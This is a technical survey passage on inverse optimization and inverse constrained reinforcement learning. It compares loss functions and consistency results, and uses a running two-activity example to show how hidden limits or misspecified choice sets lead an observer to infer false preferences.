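Keshavarz and colleagues rule out zero weights by fixing the part of the objective that the observer already knows. For instance, if a consumer maximizes the enjoyment of goods minus the price paid, the price sets the scale. They tested this on 200 simulated purchases of five products. The model family was wrong, because the true utility was a sum of square roots and the fitted one was quadratic, but the relative error on test data was still only 6%.

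The distance loss is much harder to minimize. For each candidate θ, the observer must find the best decisions before measuring how far they are from the observed ones, which puts one optimization problem inside another (a *bilevel program*). The loss can also jump, as it does from 7.24 to 0.02 at θ1 = 0.5 in the table.

Aswani and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general by constructing an inverse problem equivalent to a known hard one. The known problem is to find three lists, a, b and c, such that the products of one entry from each list are as close as possible to the matching numbers in a three-dimensional table. In the equivalent inverse problem, the conditions select a cell of the table, the person's best decision is the product of the three entries for that cell, and the log records the number in the table. Minimizing the distance loss over the unknown lists then solves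 the original problem.

In that construction, the unknown parameters multiply one another, whereas most applications use linear objectives. But Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues note that the distance loss gives NP-hard bilevel programs even when the candidate objectives are linear. The problem is easy if every record comes from the same linear program, because the observer can then solve one convex problem per constraint and keep the best answer.

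### Estimates that jump between constraints

The record (2.8, 1.0) led to θ1 = 0.5 because equal weights point in the direction (1,1), which is the coefficient vector of the four-hour limit.

This happens because the weights can be written as a sum of constraint vectors, each times a multiplier, and the suboptimality loss is then the sum of each multiplier times the slack in its constraint. The record leaves 0.2 hours of slack in both the four-hour limit and the cap on the first activity. For the weights to sum to one, the observer can put a multiplier of 0.5 on the limit, for a loss of 0.1, or a multiplier of 1 on the cap, for a loss of 0.2. A mixture gives a loss in between, so the observer minimizes the loss by using only the limit.

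Suppose the logged decision is (2.9, 0.8) instead, which is also close to (3,1). The loss is now 0.1 for the cap and 0.15 for the limit, so the estimate jumps to θ1 = 1. If the person's true weight is 0.7, neither record gives an estimate close to it. The estimate jumps in the same way under the distance loss, because a tie provides more predicted decisions to choose from, and one of them is likely to be closer to the record.

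Shahmoradi and Lee (2019), in *Quantile Inverse Optimization*, show how fragile such estimates can be. In their example, two activities can each take any value from 0 to 2.5, and four records lie near the corner where both are at their maximum. The standard method puts all the weight on the second activity. Moving two of the records by 0.1 in each coordinate shifts all the weight to the first, as does adding one outlier to the original data. The new weights also allow predictions far from most of the records, because a person who cares only about the first activity might do any amount of the second.

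They define two measures of this problem. *Inverse stability* is the smallest shift in the data that leaves the method with none of its original estimates. *Forward stability* is the largest distance between the data and any decision that the estimated weights allow. The two often conflict.

Their remedy borrows from robust regression. The method minimizes a chosen quantile of the errors, such as the error that 90% of the records stay below, instead of their sum, so the worst tenth of the records can't distort the estimate. It also looks for a set of weights whose predictions all stay within a given distance of the remaining records. In the running example, suppose every prediction must lie within 0.3 of (2.8, 1.0). Weights of 0.5 fail because they allow (1,3), and weights of 1 fail because they allow (3,0). All weights strictly between 0.5 and 1 pass, and this range is a much better summary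 of the record.

This approach requires solving a large mixed-integer program, which Shahmoradi and Lee break into many smaller ones. The observer also has to decide how much of the data to ignore. If the discarded tenth consists of real decisions made in unusual circumstances, those records may reveal the most about the person's goals.

### What more data can fix

Statisticians usually require at least that an estimate improve as data accumulate. Aswani and colleagues distinguish two versions of this requirement. An estimate is *risk consistent* if its prediction error approaches the lowest error possible within the assumed family, even if the true objective lies outside that family. This is enough for someone who only wants forecasts. Learning a person's goals requires an estimate that is also *estimation consistent*, meaning that it approaches the true parameter, which must lie in the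 family.

They prove that minimizing the distance loss is estimation consistent under some regularity conditions and a three-part identifiability condition:

1. Each record equals a best decision plus an error. The error averages zero, has finite variance, and is independent of both the conditions and the best decision.
2. For every wrong θ, there is a positive probability of conditions under which it predicts different decisions from the true θ.
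3. For every θ, ties for the best decision have probability zero.

The main idea of the proof is that, under these conditions, the expected distance loss splits into two parts: the squared distance between the true best decision and the predicted one, and the variance of the errors. The variance is the same for every θ, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The squared distance is zero for the true θ and positive for any other.

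With a fixed feasible set, the running example violates the third condition because θ1 = 0.5 always produces a tie. If the limits or travel times vary continuously from evening to evening, a tie at any given θ usually has probability zero.

Risk consistency does not require the family to contain a true parameter, but Aswani and colleagues prove it in full only for objectives with strict curvature. For other concave objectives, they prove a weaker version in which the forecast includes all decisions within a small tolerance of the best. The tolerance smooths out the jumps in the distance loss.

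They also show that the KKT and first-order estimators lack both kinds of consistency. In their counterexample, a person chooses x between 0 and 10 to maximize (θ + u)·x − x², where the true θ is 10 and u is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The best decision is 5 when u = 0 and 10 when u = 20. The recorded decision is off by 1 in either direction, so it is 4 or 6 when u = 0 and 9 or 11 when u = 20.

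The first-order estimator minimizes the sum of squared losses. For θ between 8 and 10, the records 4 and 6 have losses of 6(θ − 8) and 6(12 − θ), so those two records alone would give an estimate of 10. The record 11 has no loss. The record 9 lies just below the cap, so it looks as if the person could have gone further but didn't want to. Its loss is θ + 2, which rises with θ and pulls the estimate down to 9.84. With the KKT loss, both records near the cap pull the estimate down, and it tends to 6.59. More data only makes the observer more confident in these wrong values.

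With the distance loss, the predicted decision when u = 20 is 10 for every θ in the allowed range from 0 to 10. Errors near the cap therefore add the same amount to every candidate's loss, and the estimate tends to 10.

With the suboptimality loss, the estimate depends on how the observer treats the impossible record 11. If the observer lets it have a negative loss, the errors at 9 and 11 cancel and the estimate tends to 10. If the observer takes absolute values, the estimate tends to 8. The same cancellation happens for any linear objective if the errors average zero and the observer neither squares nor truncates the losses. So the counterexample rules out a general guarantee for losses of this kind, but it doesn't show that they always give wrong estimates.

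Aswani and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations and on real data:

| Test | Records | Distance | KKT | First-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear objective: error in θ | 10 | 0.262 | 0.869 | 0.555 |
| Linear objective: error in θ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.817 | 0.478 |
| Quadratic objective: error in θ | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.296 |
| Wrong curvature: excess prediction error | 10 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
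| Wrong curvature: excess prediction error | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Thermostat: prediction error | 1,000 | 1.31 | 2.22 | 2.21 |

The two convex methods do worst in the linear case, because nearly all the best decisions lie at a limit. A hundred times more data hardly improves their results. In the test with the wrong curvature, the KKT method did best with ten records, so consistency does not guarantee better results in small samples.

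The thermostat data came from a building on the Berkeley campus. In the model, occupants trade energy use against comfort, and the temperature they find comfortable rises with the outdoor temperature. The distance method predicted settings on 14,500 held-out records far better than the other methods. Nobody knows the occupants' true θ, so this is evidence only about prediction.

For these tests, the distance method tried a grid of candidate values, which is practical for up to about five parameters. For larger problems, Aswani and colleagues first smooth the decisions by averaging records made under similar conditions, then minimize the suboptimality of the smoothed decisions. This minimization problem is convex, and they prove that the method is consistent for strictly curved objectives. In a simulation with 100 unknown parameters and 1,000 records, its estimation error was 2.7, compared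 with 17.8 for the KKT method and 8.2 for the first-order method.

### Errors that cannot average to zero

Many of these results require errors that average zero. They cannot average zero if the true decision is at a corner of the feasible set, every recorded decision is feasible, and some records contain errors.

Take the corner (3,1) and let the error be (w1, w2). A feasible record can't exceed the cap on the first activity, so w1 ≤ 0. It can't exceed the four-hour limit either, so w1 + w2 ≤ 0. If the errors average zero, so do w1 and w1 + w2. A quantity that is never positive can average zero only if it is always zero, so w1 = w2 = 0 and there are no errors. The argument works at any corner, because the binding constraints there determine the point completely.

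Feasible errors at a corner therefore push the average record away from it. Suppose a thousand such records average (2.8, 1.0). For a fixed linear problem, the average suboptimality loss depends only on the average record, so the estimate is θ1 = 0.5, the same as for one record. The observer can also cause this problem by deleting impossible records like (3.2, 1) while keeping ones like (2.8, 1), which turns harmless errors into a bias.

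*Pooled Inverse Optimization* deals with repeated observations of one decision. Earlier distance-based methods estimate a separate "true" decision for each observation, so the problem grows with the data. The pooled method fits one decision to all the observations. With squared distances, it needs only their average, and it looks for the closest point to that average that some weights would make optimal.

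If the recording errors are independent and average zero, the expected error of this estimate from K records is at most 2σ/√K, where σ² is the expected squared size of one recording error. The true decision is one of the candidate points, so the estimate is no further from the average record than the true decision is. By the triangle inequality, the estimate is therefore at most twice as far from the true decision as the average record is, and the expected distance from the average record to the true decision is at most σ/√K.

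If the average is (2.8, 1.0), the closest such point is (2.9, 1.1), which lies on the edge between (3,1) and (1,3). Only θ1 = 0.5 makes that point optimal. A second step therefore rounds the estimate to a corner of that edge, if the corner passes a test of fit. If it rounds to (3,1), the method reports all weights from 0.5 to 1. With squared distances, the probability that this recovers the right corner and its whole cone tends to one.

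The method is also fast, with a median running time of 8 milliseconds for 50 variables and 10,000 records. The standard mixed-integer formulation reached its time limit at 100 records. One application uses national survey data to find, for each woman, the diet within nutrient limits that is closest to her average reported intake. Averaging removes random errors in such reports, but if people consistently leave out snacks, the average is wrong however many days they report.

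### Recording errors and habitual lapses

The observer should filter out errors in the log but keep the person's habitual lapses in the forecast. Those lapses usually can't average to zero, because actual decisions have to stay within the constraints. If an activity is capped at three hours, a recording error can make the log show 3.2, but the person can't spend more than three. When the best decision is at a corner of the feasible set, every lapse therefore moves the person inward or along an edge.

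If the person accepts anything within δ of the best value, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues recommend the *bounded-rationality loss*:

max{ suboptimality loss − δ, 0 }.

This ignores any lapse within the tolerance and counts only the excess. The observer rarely knows δ, so they also propose estimating it together with θ:

minimize δ over θ and δ ≥ 0
subject to: suboptimality loss of every record ≤ δ.

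The result is the smallest tolerance that accounts for all the records. The problem is convex if the objective is linear in θ, and it minimizes the worst suboptimality loss instead of the average. A single bad record can therefore determine the answer, so they recommend this method only if there are no other sources of error.

Because the method minimises the tolerance, it attributes as much behaviour as it can to goals rather than lapses. Suppose someone with weights (0.7, 0.3) usually picks (3,1) but sometimes forgets the last hour and ends up at (3,0). The method returns θ1 = 1 and δ = 0, which describes a perfectly rational person who doesn't value the second activity at all. If the same person also sometimes stops the first activity half an hour early, at (2.5, 1), no single goal can explain all the lapses, because they shorten different activities. The estimate then becomes θ1 = 0.67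 and δ = 0.33, which is close to the truth.

Aswani (2017), in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization*, studies decisions that are only approximately optimal and are also measured with noise. He shows that earlier approaches are inconsistent in this case, and proposes a method that consistently estimates both the parameters and the amount of suboptimality under mild conditions. The method predicts a set of acceptable decisions rather than a single one, and doesn't assign them probabilities.

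### The losses of reward learning

Reward-learning researchers more often assume a probability for every mistake. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person picks x with probability

exp(β·f(x,θ)) / Σ exp(β·f(y,θ)),

where the sum runs over all options y, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded choices most likely. This is the same as minimizing

(1/β)·log Σ exp(β·f(y,θ)) − f(x,θ).

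The first term is a smoothed version of the best available value. With N options, it exceeds the true maximum by at most log(N)/β. The Boltzmann loss is therefore a smoothed suboptimality loss, and the two converge as β grows.

*Maximum-margin* methods modify the suboptimality loss in another way. They require the chosen option to beat each alternative y by a margin m(y,x), which is zero for the chosen option itself and usually larger for options that differ more from it:

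max over y in X of [f(y,θ) + m(y,x)] − f(x,θ).

The incenter method of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues uses the same idea, with distance as the margin.

These losses treat mistakes differently, as a comparison between two answers shows. Suppose 70% of the recorded judgements favour answer A over answer B, and the observer estimates the gap between their scores. The suboptimality loss gives a gap of zero, because any positive gap increases the loss on the minority's choices without reducing it on the majority's. With a margin of 1, the maximum-margin loss gives a gap of 1. The Boltzmann loss with β = 1, here the Bradley–Terry model, gives log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 90% favour A, the first two estimates stay the same and the Boltzmann estimate rises to about 2.2.

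The maximum-margin loss assumes that the recorded choices are clearly better than the alternatives, with occasional exceptions, and it recovers only which answer the majority prefers. The Boltzmann loss assumes that mistakes become exponentially rarer as they get worse, and it uses how often choices disagree to estimate how strong the preference is. The distance loss assumes that errors are unrelated to value and average out in the space of decisions, which makes sense for a faulty thermostat sensor but has no obvious meaning for a choice between two answers.

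The Boltzmann rule solves the problem of feasible errors when it correctly describes how people choose. Suppose the five corners of the running example are the only options, and a person with θ1 = 0.64 follows the rule with β = 3.7. They pick (3,1) about 71% of the time, (3,0) 19% and (1,3) 9%, so their average decision is about (2.8, 1.0). Minimizing the suboptimality loss gives θ1 = 0.5 however long the observer watches. The Boltzmann estimate approaches 0.64 as the observer sees more decisions, because the rule predicts how often each error should occur.

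The same method fails if the errors come from another source, such as faulty records. Suppose a person with θ1 = 0.9 picks (3,1) every evening, but the log swaps the two activities in one entry out of ten. The records then show (1,3) a tenth of the time and never (3,0). A Boltzmann observer would infer that the person chooses carefully and is almost indifferent between the activities, with the best-fitting θ1 approaching 0.5 as the fitted β grows without limit. The suboptimality and distance losses also give 0.5, with a perfect fit. Shahmoradi and Lee's approach would do better if the observer knew to ignore the worst-fitting tenth of the records, because it would keep the whole range between 0.5 and 1, which includes the true weight.

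## When the observer is wrong about the available options

If some of the options a person seems to have rejected were never available to them, the observer can mistake that limit for a preference.

### How a hidden limit becomes a false preference

Suppose again that the second activity closes after one hour, that the observer doesn't know this, and that the person's true weights are (0.3, 0.7). The person would prefer (1,3), worth 2.4 to them, but has to settle for (3,1), worth 1.6. The observer concludes as usual that θ1 is at least 0.5, which fits this choice perfectly. But every weight in that range reverses the person's preference between the two options, except 0.5, which makes them equal.

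The prices from the dual problem show where the error comes from. Let μ be the price of the hidden limit x2 ≤ 1. The choice (3,1) is optimal for the person because

θ1 = λ0 + λ1 and θ2 = λ0 + μ.

The observer's model has no μ, so the observer estimates the weights that remain after subtracting it, (0.3, 0.7 − μ). Any μ from 0.4 to 0.7 satisfies the conditions. Rescaled to sum to one, the remaining weights run from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), which is exactly the observer's range.

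Watching the person in other situations usually narrows the range around the truth. Here it can do the opposite. Suppose the hidden limit stays in place on two more evenings, when the limits that the observer knows about are different:

| Evening | Limits the observer knows | Choice | Values of θ1 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | x1 ≤ 3, x2 ≤ 3, x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | (3,1) | 0.5 to 1 |
| First activity closes early | x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 3, x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | (1,1) | only 1 |
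| Short evening | x1 ≤ 3, x2 ≤ 3, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | (1,1) | only 0.5 |

On the second evening, the observer thinks the person could have spent two more hours on the second activity but preferred to do nothing. Only θ1 = 1 fits this choice, and it also fits the ordinary evening. The extra data have made the observer's estimate more precise but moved it even further from the truth.

The observer can detect the error once the short evening is added. The observer thinks the person could have exchanged time on either activity for time on the other that evening, so only equal weights fit it, and no weights fit all three evenings. The observer needs both unusual evenings to detect the error. The ordinary evening and the short one alone would give θ1 = 0.5 with a perfect fit.

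Even if the observer knows that something is wrong, minimizing the suboptimality loss over the three evenings still gives the wrong estimate. Every θ1 from 0.5 to 1 minimizes the loss, with a total of 1, while the true value of 0.3 has a total loss of 2.6.

Suppose the observer settles on θ1 = 0.75. As long as the second activity closes early, this estimate correctly predicts the person's choice on ordinary evenings and does no harm. Once the early closing ends, an assistant that uses the estimate still recommends (3,1), which is worth 1.6 to the person, a third less than the 2.4 they could get from (1,3).

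### Robust inverse optimization

The method in *Robust inverse optimization* (Ghobadi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) protects against uncertainty about the person's behaviour, but not against errors about which options are available. It replaces the single observed decision with a set of decisions the person may have made, and looks for an objective that holds up across the whole set. This set may lie partly or wholly outside the feasible region, but the observer still has to know what that region is. In the hidden-limit example, the record (3,1) is exactly right, so allowing for errors in it would not help.

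Sometimes the person is the one who allows for uncertainty. Suppose someone books (3, 0.2) and keeps 0.8 hours free in case everything takes a quarter longer than planned. An observer who doesn't know this thinks the person could have spent the free time on the second activity, so the only weight that fits is θ1 = 1, which makes the second activity worthless. If the observer instead uses the person's actual constraint, 1.25·(x1 + x2) ≤ 4, no time is left over and any θ1 from 0.5 to 1 fits.

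*Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (Chan and Kaw, 2018) develops methods for estimating this kind of safety margin together with the objective. One motivating application is radiotherapy, where planners allow for breathing, patient misalignment, and uncertainty about how deep a beam delivers its peak dose. The margin shrinks the set of plans the planner considers acceptable, so a careful plan looks suboptimal to an observer who assumes the full set.

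### Inferring the limits from known preferences

An observer who knows the person's weights can infer the constraints instead. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, assume that the objective is linear and known, and that several feasible decisions have been recorded without noise. They look for linear constraints that allow all of these decisions and make the best one optimal.

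They prove that the inferred region must contain every observed decision and every weighted average of them, and must exclude anything better than the best observed decision. Any region that meets these conditions works, provided it also satisfies the constraints the observer already knows. This makes the calculation much easier. The original problem involves multiplying unknown coefficients by unknown prices. If the observer instead adds a constraint that excludes anything better than the best observed decision, that decision is automatically optimal, and the observer only has to check that the others are feasible.

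Suppose an observer knows that the weights are (0.3, 0.7) and sees the person choose (3,1), which is worth 1.6. Anything worth more must have been unavailable. This rules out (1,3), so the observer learns that there is a hidden limit, but not what it is. The real limit is one hour of the second activity, but the choice doesn't rule out an option of spending 2.2 hours on it and none on the first, because that would be worth only 1.54. (3,1) may even have been the person's only option. The observer learns more from the evening when the first activity closed early. The person chose (1,1), worth 1.0, so they can't have had access to more than about 1.43 hours of the second activity.

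To pick one region from the many that fit, Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh minimize a loss function, such as the distance from a prior belief about the constraints. They guarantee that the chosen region explains the decisions, but not that it is the true one. The method also depends on the weights being right. An observer who wrongly believes they are (0.7, 0.3) finds that (3,1) is already the best option under the known constraints, and sees no sign of a hidden one.

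Decisions that an expert has rejected can show the limits more directly. *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* (Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi, 2022) again assumes a known objective, and looks for a convex region that contains every accepted decision and excludes every rejected one. Such a region exists if no rejected decision is a weighted average of accepted ones. If the constraints are linear, the method needs at most one for each rejected decision, plus one to make the best accepted decision optimal.

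They tested this on radiotherapy plans for breast cancer. Oncologists often accept plans that break the official guidelines, and no plan in the data met all eight of them. The method learned ten linear constraints from 60% of the plans. Among the remaining plans, 98.4% of those that satisfied the constraints had been accepted, and 94.2% of those accepted satisfied the constraints. But only five of the 105 plans were real. The researchers made the other 100 by randomly changing the doses in those five and gave each copy the same label as its original. All the rejected plans came from a single patient, and most of the test plans closely resembled plans used for training. The results show that the method can separate these groups of similar plans, but they are weak evidence that it has learned how oncologists decide.

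The method also treats every rejection as evidence of a constraint. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi note that an oncologist may reject a plan that meets all the guidelines, believing that a better one is achievable. This judgement about the alternatives could change from patient to patient even if the limits stayed the same.

Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, allow the constraints to change with circumstances. Their method assumes that the objective is linear and that the observer knows it. It learns the feasible region by stretching, rotating and shifting a simple shape, such as a triangle, by amounts that depend on the circumstances. They use versions of the distance loss and the suboptimality loss that also penalize decisions outside the learned region. Each loss is zero exactly when the observed decision is optimal in the learned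 problem.

One of their examples shows why learning an objective is sometimes a poor substitute for learning a constraint. Two power generators must together meet a fixed demand, so the cheaper one produces all the power, and production switches abruptly when the other becomes cheaper. An observer who doesn't know about the demand constraint and fits a quadratic objective predicts a gradual change instead. Unlike in the hidden-limit example, the preference the observer wrongly infers fits badly, so the error is at least visible.

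In another experiment, Ren and colleagues simulated a network that connected five regions with five transmission lines. The observer knew the demand, costs and capacities, but not where the lines ran. The method took 23.5 seconds to find a network that explained all 100 training decisions with zero loss, compared with their estimate of about 45 minutes to check every possible network. However, the network it found had only four lines, so the recovered constraints were wrong even though the objective was known, the data had no noise, and the fit was perfect. The error wouldn't matter for predicting production under similar conditions, but it would matter to someone deciding which line to repair.

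### Inferring limits and preferences together

Usually the observer knows neither the weights nor all of the constraints. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh avoid this case because the observer can then make a decision optimal by choosing constraints and an objective that fit it.

Chan and Kaw do address a version of it. They assume the observer knows the right-hand side of each constraint (the 4 in x1 + x2 ≤ 4) but not the coefficients on the left, and sees one decision. Their method finds how close each constraint can come to the decision, given any restrictions on its coefficients, and uses the coefficients of the closest constraint as the weights. This requires solving only one convex problem per constraint and gives the best possible fit. If there are no restrictions on the coefficients, the fit is always perfect, because the observer can move a constraint until it touches the decision. In that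 case, they choose the coefficients that differ least from a prior estimate.

Suppose the record is (2.8, 1.0) and the prior estimate is the usual set of constraints. If the observer measures changes in the coefficients by straight-line distance, two changes tie for smallest: adjusting the four-hour limit, which gives θ1 ≈ 0.51, and adjusting the cap on the first activity, which gives θ1 ≈ 0.98. The method guarantees the fit, but the inferred preference depends on how the observer breaks the tie. With the record (3, 1), the method changes nothing because the decision already lies on the boundaries of two known constraints, so the false preference caused by the hidden limit remains.

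In the mixed-integer program that Chan and colleagues describe, the observer instead knows the coefficients and has to infer the weights and the right-hand sides. A binary variable for each constraint indicates whether the constraint binds or its dual variable is zero. The program returns the combination of weights and right-hand sides closest to a prior guess.

Suppose the observer's prior guess is weights of (0.3, 0.7), a total of four hours, and a cap of three hours on each activity. The guess is correct except that the second activity is really capped at one hour, so the person chooses (3, 1). The observer can explain this choice by changing the weights to (0.5, 0.5), a total change of 0.4, or by lowering the second cap from three hours to one, a change of 2. The program picks the smaller change and gets the preference wrong. If the observer writes the limits in days, lowering the cap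 is a change of only 0.083, and the program correctly finds the hidden limit. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on how the observer weighs an unusual preference against an unusual limit.

An observer can reasonably make that trade-off using outside knowledge, such as how often venues close early. Without that knowledge, better algorithms won't help, because the two explanations fit the observed choices equally well.

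### Which errors about the options do the most harm

A person's *choice set*, the options they actually choose from, may be smaller than the set of options that physically exist. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger pack infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

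They sort errors about the choice set by two criteria. One is whether the robot's assumed set leaves out real options, includes extra ones, or both. The other is whether the best option in the real and assumed sets combined was actually available to the human. They set aside cases in which the human does something the robot thought impossible, because the robot would then know its assumptions were wrong and could switch to a safe default.

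Their experiments used four simulated 20 × 20 grids. A robot starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner, and the squares between contain varying amounts of lava. The reward depends on the goal, the lava and the number of steps. The robot knows how much the goal is worth but not the weights on lava and steps. For each type of error, the researchers randomly drew six pairs of choice sets per grid, made up of routes that would be optimal under some possible reward. A simulated human demonstrated the best route in their real choice set, and the robot updated its beliefs as if the human were Boltzmann-rational and had chosen from the other set in the pair.

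Regret here means how much worse the robot did than one that knew the real choice set. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes moves the robot's beliefs closer to the truth.

| Class | Robot's assumed choice set | Best option open to the human? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | leaves out real options | yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | includes extra options | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | does both | yes | −0.001 |
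| B2 | includes extra options | no | 0.228 |
| B3 | does both | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The averages differ because of rare, severe failures. The largest regret in class B3 was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3.

Freedman and colleagues prove that some errors cancel out on average. Suppose the human would demonstrate the same route with either of two choice sets. Then the robot's beliefs depend only on which set it assumes. If assuming the first set when the second is real makes the robot do worse by some amount, the opposite mistake makes it do better by the same amount. When both mistakes are equally likely, expected regret is zero. This explains why the results for A1 and A2 are mirror images. Individual errors can still be harmful, since regret in both classes had a standard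 deviation of about 0.5. A robot that always errs in the harmful direction would not benefit from the cancellation.

Errors in class B3 can be catastrophic because the human's choice may be the worst option in the set the robot assumes was available. In one case, the human could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the human could also have taken several shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that the human wanted a long route with plenty of lava, which was the opposite of the human's actual preference.

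The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the second activity is closed all evening, and a person with weights (0.3, 0.7) chooses three hours of the first activity over two. The observer thinks the options were (3,0), (3,1) and (1,3). Of these, (3,0) is the worst by the person's weights. The observer infers that the second activity is worth nothing or is even unpleasant, although the person values it more than twice as much as the first. Including the person's real alternative, (2,0), would give the observer at least one correct comparison, showing that the person likes the first activity.

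Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of assuming a large choice set, so that the robot is less likely to leave out the human's real alternatives. But the original hidden-limit example belongs to class B2, in which the observer's set is already too large, and the observer still gets the preference backwards. A larger set protects against the worst failures, but it doesn't help when the observer wrongly thinks the person rejected an option.

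Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the random choice sets also make the averages hard to apply to real people. On a fifth grid, they simulated a more realistic bias, in which the human took "goal" to mean the place where a route has to end, and so never considered a route that avoided the lava but stopped elsewhere. The robot assumed that the human had considered this route and rejected it, and its regret was 0.67, which was worse than the average for class B2.

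### Learning constraints from sequential behaviour

A *constrained MDP* adds one or more costs to an MDP and limits how much of each the agent may incur. The limit can apply to the expected discounted total, so an agent can offset a high-cost move with low-cost ones afterwards. It can also apply to each trajectory, which may be stricter, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

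*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers constraints from the behaviour of an expert who respects them. Most methods assume that the reward is known. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) justifies this assumption by pointing out that most reward functions amount to "do this task while not doing these other things". Designers can often specify the task themselves, so they need demonstrations only for what the agent should avoid.

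An early approach, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. Suppose the five corners of the running example are the only options, the observer knows that the weights are (0.3, 0.7), and the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If all five options are open, the person picks (3,1) about 18% of the time. If the two options with three hours of the second activity are unavailable, that share rises to 59%. Each evening the person picks (3,1) therefore multiplies the odds of the hidden limit, relative to no limit, by more than three.

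However, maximizing likelihood alone can infer constraints that don't exist. Forbidding everything except (3,1) would raise the probability of (3,1) to 100%, even though nothing prevents the person from choosing (3,0). The method therefore adds constraints one at a time and looks for the smallest set that explains the behaviour well.

Later methods use neural networks to represent constraints in larger problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual procedure. The learner trains a policy that maximizes the reward under its current guess at the constraints, compares the result with the expert's behaviour, and updates the guess. It repeats these steps until the policy reproduces the demonstrations. The learner may have to try unsafe behaviour during this process.

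*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by using the KKT conditions from inverse optimization. Its method first learns a model of how the system responds to actions, using only safe demonstrations. It uses this model to generate small variations on the expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward. Because the expert could have made these changes but didn't, the method treats them as evidence of a constraint. It then trains a neural network to mark the variations as forbidden and the demonstrations as allowed, while roughly satisfying the KKT conditions. In simulated robot control tasks, it recovered constraints better and produced safer policies than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. Those methods also needed data from behaviour that might break the constraints.

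The main version of this method still relies on knowing the reward. Suppose the observer believes that the weights are (0.3, 0.7) and sees the person choose (3, 1), which would be worth 1.6. The variation (2.9, 1.1) would be worth 1.64, so the observer marks it as forbidden. If the person's real weights are (0.7, 0.3), the observer has inferred a limit that doesn't exist. This reverses the original error, in which a real limit led the observer to infer a false preference.

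Other researchers look for a single constraint that experts respect across several tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) proves guarantees about the performance and safety of the learned policy, even if the expert is not optimal. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which uses the same approach, gives the version for a single task:

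minimize (expert's reward − learner's reward)
subject to: learner's cost ≤ expert's cost, for every candidate cost function.

If the true cost function is among the candidates, a learner that satisfies these conditions is at least as safe as the expert, without needing to know which one it is. This guarantee is useful for imitating an expert, but it applies to the policy on that task and doesn't show that the learner has identified the constraint.

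Even a successful method may recover something other than the constraint the designer had in mind. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), inverse constraint learning recovers a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable whatever the agent does next. For example, a careful driver never hits a wall and never drives at high speed just in front of one, so the learned constraint forbids both. The speed it allows near a wall depends on the car's brakes, so it could be too loose for a heavier vehicle and too strict for one that stops more quickly. A backward reachable tube can therefore generalize well only to environments that respond to actions in much the same way, although the 2024 survey describes learned constraints as generalizing well across environments.

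### Why constraints and penalties can look the same

The hidden limit led to a false preference because its price acted like a penalty on the second activity. The same thing happens in a constrained MDP. If the limit applies to the expected total cost, strong duality gives a price λ such that the best policy under the constraint is also optimal for the reward

r(s,a) − λ·c(s,a),

where c is the cost. An observer who uses ordinary IRL and doesn't know about the constraint can fit this combined reward perfectly.

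Changing the conditions can sometimes distinguish a hidden limit from a fixed penalty, because only the limit's price depends on the situation. In the running example, that price was 0.7 on the evening when the first activity closed early and 0.4 on the short evening. A second person faces no hidden limit but dislikes the noise at the second activity enough to take 0.5 off the value of each hour there, which makes their effective weights (0.3, 0.2). Both people choose (3,1) on an ordinary evening, but when the first activity closes early, the person with the hidden limit chooses (1,1) and the one who dislikes the noise chooses (1,3).

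But if the penalty applies only beyond the limit and is steep enough, such variation won't help. Suppose the noise starts after the first hour and then takes 0.8 off the value of each further hour. An hour of the second activity is worth 0.7, so this person never stays longer than one hour, however the other limits change. To distinguish this person from someone who has to leave after an hour, the observer would have to make staying longer more valuable, for example by paying 0.5 for each hour of the second activity. The person who dislikes the noise would then stay longer, but the one with the hidden limit still couldn't.

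*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that some requirements, such as not hitting pedestrians, are more natural as hard constraints than as penalties. Ordinary driving may not show whether a driver has a constraint or a large penalty in mind, because the benefit of hitting someone is never large enough to test the difference. A system that learned a large penalty would drive as carefully as one that learned a constraint until the reward for breaking the rule exceeded the penalty.

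Even an observer who correctly identifies a constraint may not know whether to preserve it. If the second activity closes early, an assistant should look for somewhere that stays open later, but if the person has promised to be home by then, it should help them leave on time. Both limits produce the same choices, so the observer would have to ask the person or know something about their circumstances to tell which one applies.

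## Guarantees about future decisions

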